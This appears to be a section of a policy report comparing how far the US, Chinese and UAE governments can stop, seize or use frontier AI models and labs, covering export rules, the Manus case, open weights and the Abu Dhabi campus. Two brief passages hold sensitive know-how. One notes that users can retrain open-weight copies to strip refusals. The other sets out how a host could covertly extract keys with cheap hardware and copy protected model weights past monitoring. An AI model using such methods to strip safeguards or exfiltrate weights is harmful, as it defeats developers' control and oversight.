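China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. An intelligence agency could cite it to demand a lab's model weights or an engineer's time. The law's own penalty for obstruction is at most 15 days' detention, unless the conduct is also a crime, but officials have many other ways to hurt a company that refuses.

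No public case shows an agency using this law on an AI company. The closest is an unnamed US official's claim to Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping Chinese military and intelligence operations. Willing help would not show that the law compels anyone, and because DeepSeek publishes its weights, the army could run its models without asking the company. The law requires people to keep intelligence work secret, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none.

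The state also has a presence inside companies. In 2021 a state fund bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and the right to name one of its three directors. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, list such "golden shares" in leading AI firms among Beijing's tools, but name no firm. A better-documented recent case is an ordinary investment in the lab Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $137 million) in March 2025 from investors that included state-backed funds in Hangzhou. This shows that the state owns part of a lab, but not that it directs the research. There is less evidence on Communist Party committees. ByteDance has had one for years, but no documented case from 2025 or 2026 shows a committee overruling a lab's managers about a model.

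Approval of public models is much better documented. An AI service for the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch. More than 700 models had done so by the end of 2025, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Products must display their registration numbers, so outsiders can check them.

In October 2026 Beijing proposed further controls on AI models that leave the country. The plan covers 23 AI technologies, and exporters had to start registering some transfers at once, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It would restrict large models based on their size, the computing used to train them, or a ranking among the world's ten most capable, and ban the export of models trained on what the state classes as "core data". DeepSeek and another lab, MiniMax, have reportedly completed the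 registration and are allowed to publish their models and license them abroad. The evidence is a single post from a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, reported in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

Like the American order of June 2026, these rules mostly apply when a model leaves the lab, so they barely affect a system that a lab keeps for its own research. But Chinese officials seem to be considering unreleased models too. AsiaOne mentions talks in July about restricting foreign access to them.

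The strongest evidence of state power is that China blocked Meta from buying Manus, an AI agent company that began in China but had moved its headquarters to Singapore. Manus moved in the summer of 2025, and Meta announced the purchase that December. China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January, and by March the authorities had summoned Manus's chief executive and chief scientist to Beijing and barred them from leaving the country, according to Tech Brew's *No exit from Beijing* (2026). On 27 April China's planning agency prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw. *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (Chan, Leung and Chan, 2026) reported that the agency's statement was one line long and did not name Meta.

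The ban is certain because the agency published it, but the evidence for the travel restrictions comes from press reports. Tech Brew wrote that it was unclear whether Beijing could legally block the sale of a company based abroad, and Meta maintained that the deal was lawful. But Beijing still had leverage, because a buyer of Manus would want its two founders, who were in the city. The case is a limited guide to what would happen to a frontier lab, because Manus built its agent largely on other companies' models. A lab with large data centres in China would have even less chance of escaping Beijing's control.

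### Could a Chinese lab refuse?

Many Western analysts assume that a Chinese lab could not refuse the state. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party, so a lab has no independent court to hear a case like Anthropic's. Its executives also know that objecting is risky. In 2020 regulators stopped the record share sale of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticized them in a speech. Officials with that power may be able to get a lab's cooperation just by asking for it.

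Chinese labs do bargain with the state, however. In July 2026 officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to the best Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Industry participants reportedly warned regulators that tighter controls would slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad (TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*). The October plan was fairly gentle, as it did not cover access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and it promised simpler licensing for open releases.

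The companies may have won those concessions, or Beijing may have wanted to make them anyway. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, describes a government that wants to spread Chinese AI around the world but worries about what stronger models can do. Either way, the talks over export rules show only that officials listen to companies when the stakes are commercial. They are poor evidence that a lab could refuse a direct order in an emergency.

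Private initiative is a more serious complication. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, recounts that Beijing launched a comprehensive national AI plan five years before ChatGPT appeared, and that after ChatGPT's release Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China. A varied group of Chinese developers caught up by building their own models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Stan reports that it has raised $15 billion from the technology company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Companies therefore hold most of the knowledge of how to train these models, and a government that seized one would face the problem that jhallard described for Washington. A travel ban would keep the researchers away from foreign rivals but wouldn't solve that problem.

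Beijing also has aims that conflict with getting the strongest AI as soon as possible. After Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing discouraged its labs from buying them. It wanted the labs to buy domestic chips, although none available was as good. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not in an all-out sprint to AGI. The episode also suggests that the state can slow its own labs without passing a law, although a government that came to believe in an intelligence explosion would probably drop the policy.

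### Why published weights loosen everyone's grip

Most leading Chinese labs publish the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. These models are usually called open, but most are only open-weight, meaning the developer does not release the training data and code (USCC, *Two Loops*, 2026).

Anthropic was able to cut off all its customers on 12 June because it keeps its weights private. Once a lab has published a model's weights, neither the lab nor its government can cut off access to the model. Users can also retrain their copies to remove refusals, so the developer loses control over whose instructions the model follows. The October plan exempts technology that is already public, so it doesn't cover these weights.

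Open models weaken other governments' controls too. The day after the American order against Anthropic, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the release as a response to the order. Training a large model takes much longer than a day, so the order influenced at most the timing and the advertising. Still, a foreign company that had just lost access to Fable had an alternative. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Its users are mainly developers who readily switch between models, so the share in the wider economy is probably lower.

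Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* reports that American companies also use these models widely, and that US officials have floated ways to restrict them, including an emergency declaration and a ban in government systems. Washington could make a Chinese model legally risky for a large American firm to use, but it would find it very hard to delete existing copies.

An earlier American rule shows how an open model can undo controls on closed ones. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved to require authorization for exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted open models and any closed model weaker than the best open one (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*), since restricting a model achieves little if anyone can download a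 better one. Each strong open release would therefore have freed more closed models from control. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before it had much effect.

Published weights let people use a model but don't give them the power to make its successor. A model with 2 trillion parameters, the size at which the October plan would apply, takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which would fill the memory of 25 Nvidia H100 chips. A city government or a university can run that many chips, but automated AI research would need vastly more.

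Open weights also limit control only while labs keep publishing them. A lab that found its models improving very quickly would have a strong commercial reason to keep the newest one private, and Beijing would have a military reason to insist on it. The October plan would give officials a convenient way to do so, because a world-leading model would be in the top ten. Everyone else would have only the last public version, which would soon be out of date.

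### A campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit, the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts. The first gigawatt, known as Stargate UAE, is for OpenAI. American companies will run much of the site, but an Emirati company is building it.

G42 is paying for the buildings of the Stargate UAE data centre, which OpenAI and Oracle will operate, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. The partners have said little about who owns the land, which is reportedly near Al Dhafra Air Base, where American troops are stationed. Microsoft has also invested in G42, but Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan controls the company. He is the UAE's national security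 adviser and the president's brother, so he would also be one of the people deciding whether to send in the army.

The United States controls the supply of chips. Its 2025 deal with the UAE allowed for up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies (SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East*). Since July 2026, some recipients in the UAE have not needed a licence. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them as the Emirati government's own agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft but not Anthropic. The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or the Commerce Department approves them again.

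G42 had made large concessions to get this far, removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, giving Microsoft a board seat, and agreeing to a monitoring system that would let American officials check who was using its clusters. Its executives have since held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the company to Americans, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. A sale would make the chips' owner answerable to Washington, but the chips would still be in Abu Dhabi.

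The Iranian attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March made the site look much less safe, and in April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. By September the Emirati authorities were planning to spread the later phases across the country instead of building them all on one campus. They were also considering air defences, underground halls and sites inside mountains, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Work on the first phase continued, although *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues, reports that the campus no longer uses the Stargate name for that phase.

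On 8 December 2026 G42's construction company, Khazna, announced that it had finished the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity. The site was only then entering commissioning, in which engineers test the equipment (Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*). Epoch AI estimates that the two buildings, if filled with modern chips, would have the computing power of about 253,000 H100s. They would draw about a tenth as much power as all of OpenAI's computing did at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median guess is that the site will reach its full gigawatt in January 2028.

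### What the host could take

The UAE's constitution allows the state to take private property for the public benefit if it pays fair compensation. The state may never need that power, because Sheikh Tahnoun, as G42's chairman, could have the company lock out its tenant, OpenAI. OpenAI could sue, but a court would not restore its access quickly. The UAE's army could also occupy the site. American troops may be close by, but using them to retake a data centre would mean attacking an ally.

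The July rule would give the United States little legal protection against an Emirati takeover. It approves the UAE's defence ministry and armed forces to receive the same chips without a licence, so on its face a takeover might not breach the licensing requirement. Washington could withdraw the approval afterwards, which would stop new deliveries but not disable the chips already delivered.

Other considerations are more likely to keep the UAE from seizing the chips. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, notes in Arab News' *Oil to algorithms* that the Gulf states could freeze payments, return to Chinese suppliers or try to seize the chips, while the United States could limit licences. The UAE also relies on American weapons against Iran, and its funds have invested in the American labs. A seizure would frighten off every other foreign tenant, and the later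 phases would become what the investor Winston Ma, quoted by Fattah and colleagues, calls "high-tech real estate with empty servers". These reasons are strong in ordinary times, but they would be weaker if Emirati leaders thought the next few months would decide who held power for decades, because a ban on future chips would take years to do much harm.

Seizing the machines wouldn't necessarily give the UAE OpenAI's model. As at Abilene, encrypted weights would be useless to whoever held the building if OpenAI kept the keys elsewhere. The company can also keep its best model out of Abu Dhabi and use the site for older models or experiments.

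The model has to be decrypted to run, however, and the host has physical access to the machines running it. Recent Nvidia chips can shield a model from whoever administers the computer. But in October 2025 academic researchers extracted secret keys from similar protections on server processors by attaching equipment costing under $1,000 to the memory of a working machine, and they used the keys to undermine Nvidia's protections too. A patient host might therefore do better to copy the weights quietly, while still on good terms with OpenAI, than to send soldiers. The American monitoring system seems designed to catch forbidden users, and it might miss a technician attaching such a device.

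Without OpenAI's weights, the UAE could still use the captured chips by downloading an open model. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that its K2-Think model builds on Alibaba's Qwen, so it already has some experience with open models. Enormous computing power and an open model would be valuable, but competitors could download the same model, and the UAE would still be far from holding the leading system.

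### Three governments compared

| | United States | China | UAE, as host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a model's public use | Did it within hours in June 2026 | Can refuse a launch or an export, but can't recall published weights | Can switch off local machines, while the lab serves customers from elsewhere |
| Stop research inside a lab | No clear legal power over American staff working at home | Courts unlikely to prevent it, but no known case | Only the part that runs on its soil |
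| Use the best model its labs or tenants have | By agreement; compulsion is untested in court | Probably on request, and freely where the weights are public | As a customer, or by copying the weights |
| Produce the next model | Needs a lab's staff | Needs a lab's staff, and has fewer top chips | Has chips, but lacks the staff |

China's government has the most control over its labs, but they still trail the leading American labs, over which Washington has weaker legal powers. The Chinese state could also move more easily from stopping a lab to using its work, because no judge would make officials justify their demands while the lab kept operating. Neither government has shown that it could keep a lab at the frontier after taking it over.

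The UAE can stop only the computing it hosts, so its influence over a lab depends on how much of the lab's computing is there. OpenAI could lose the first two buildings of the campus and hardly slow down. The finished 5-gigawatt campus would draw more than twice as much power as all of OpenAI's computing did at the end of 2025. If OpenAI came to rely on most of that capacity, both the company and the US government would have to take a threat to turn it off seriously.
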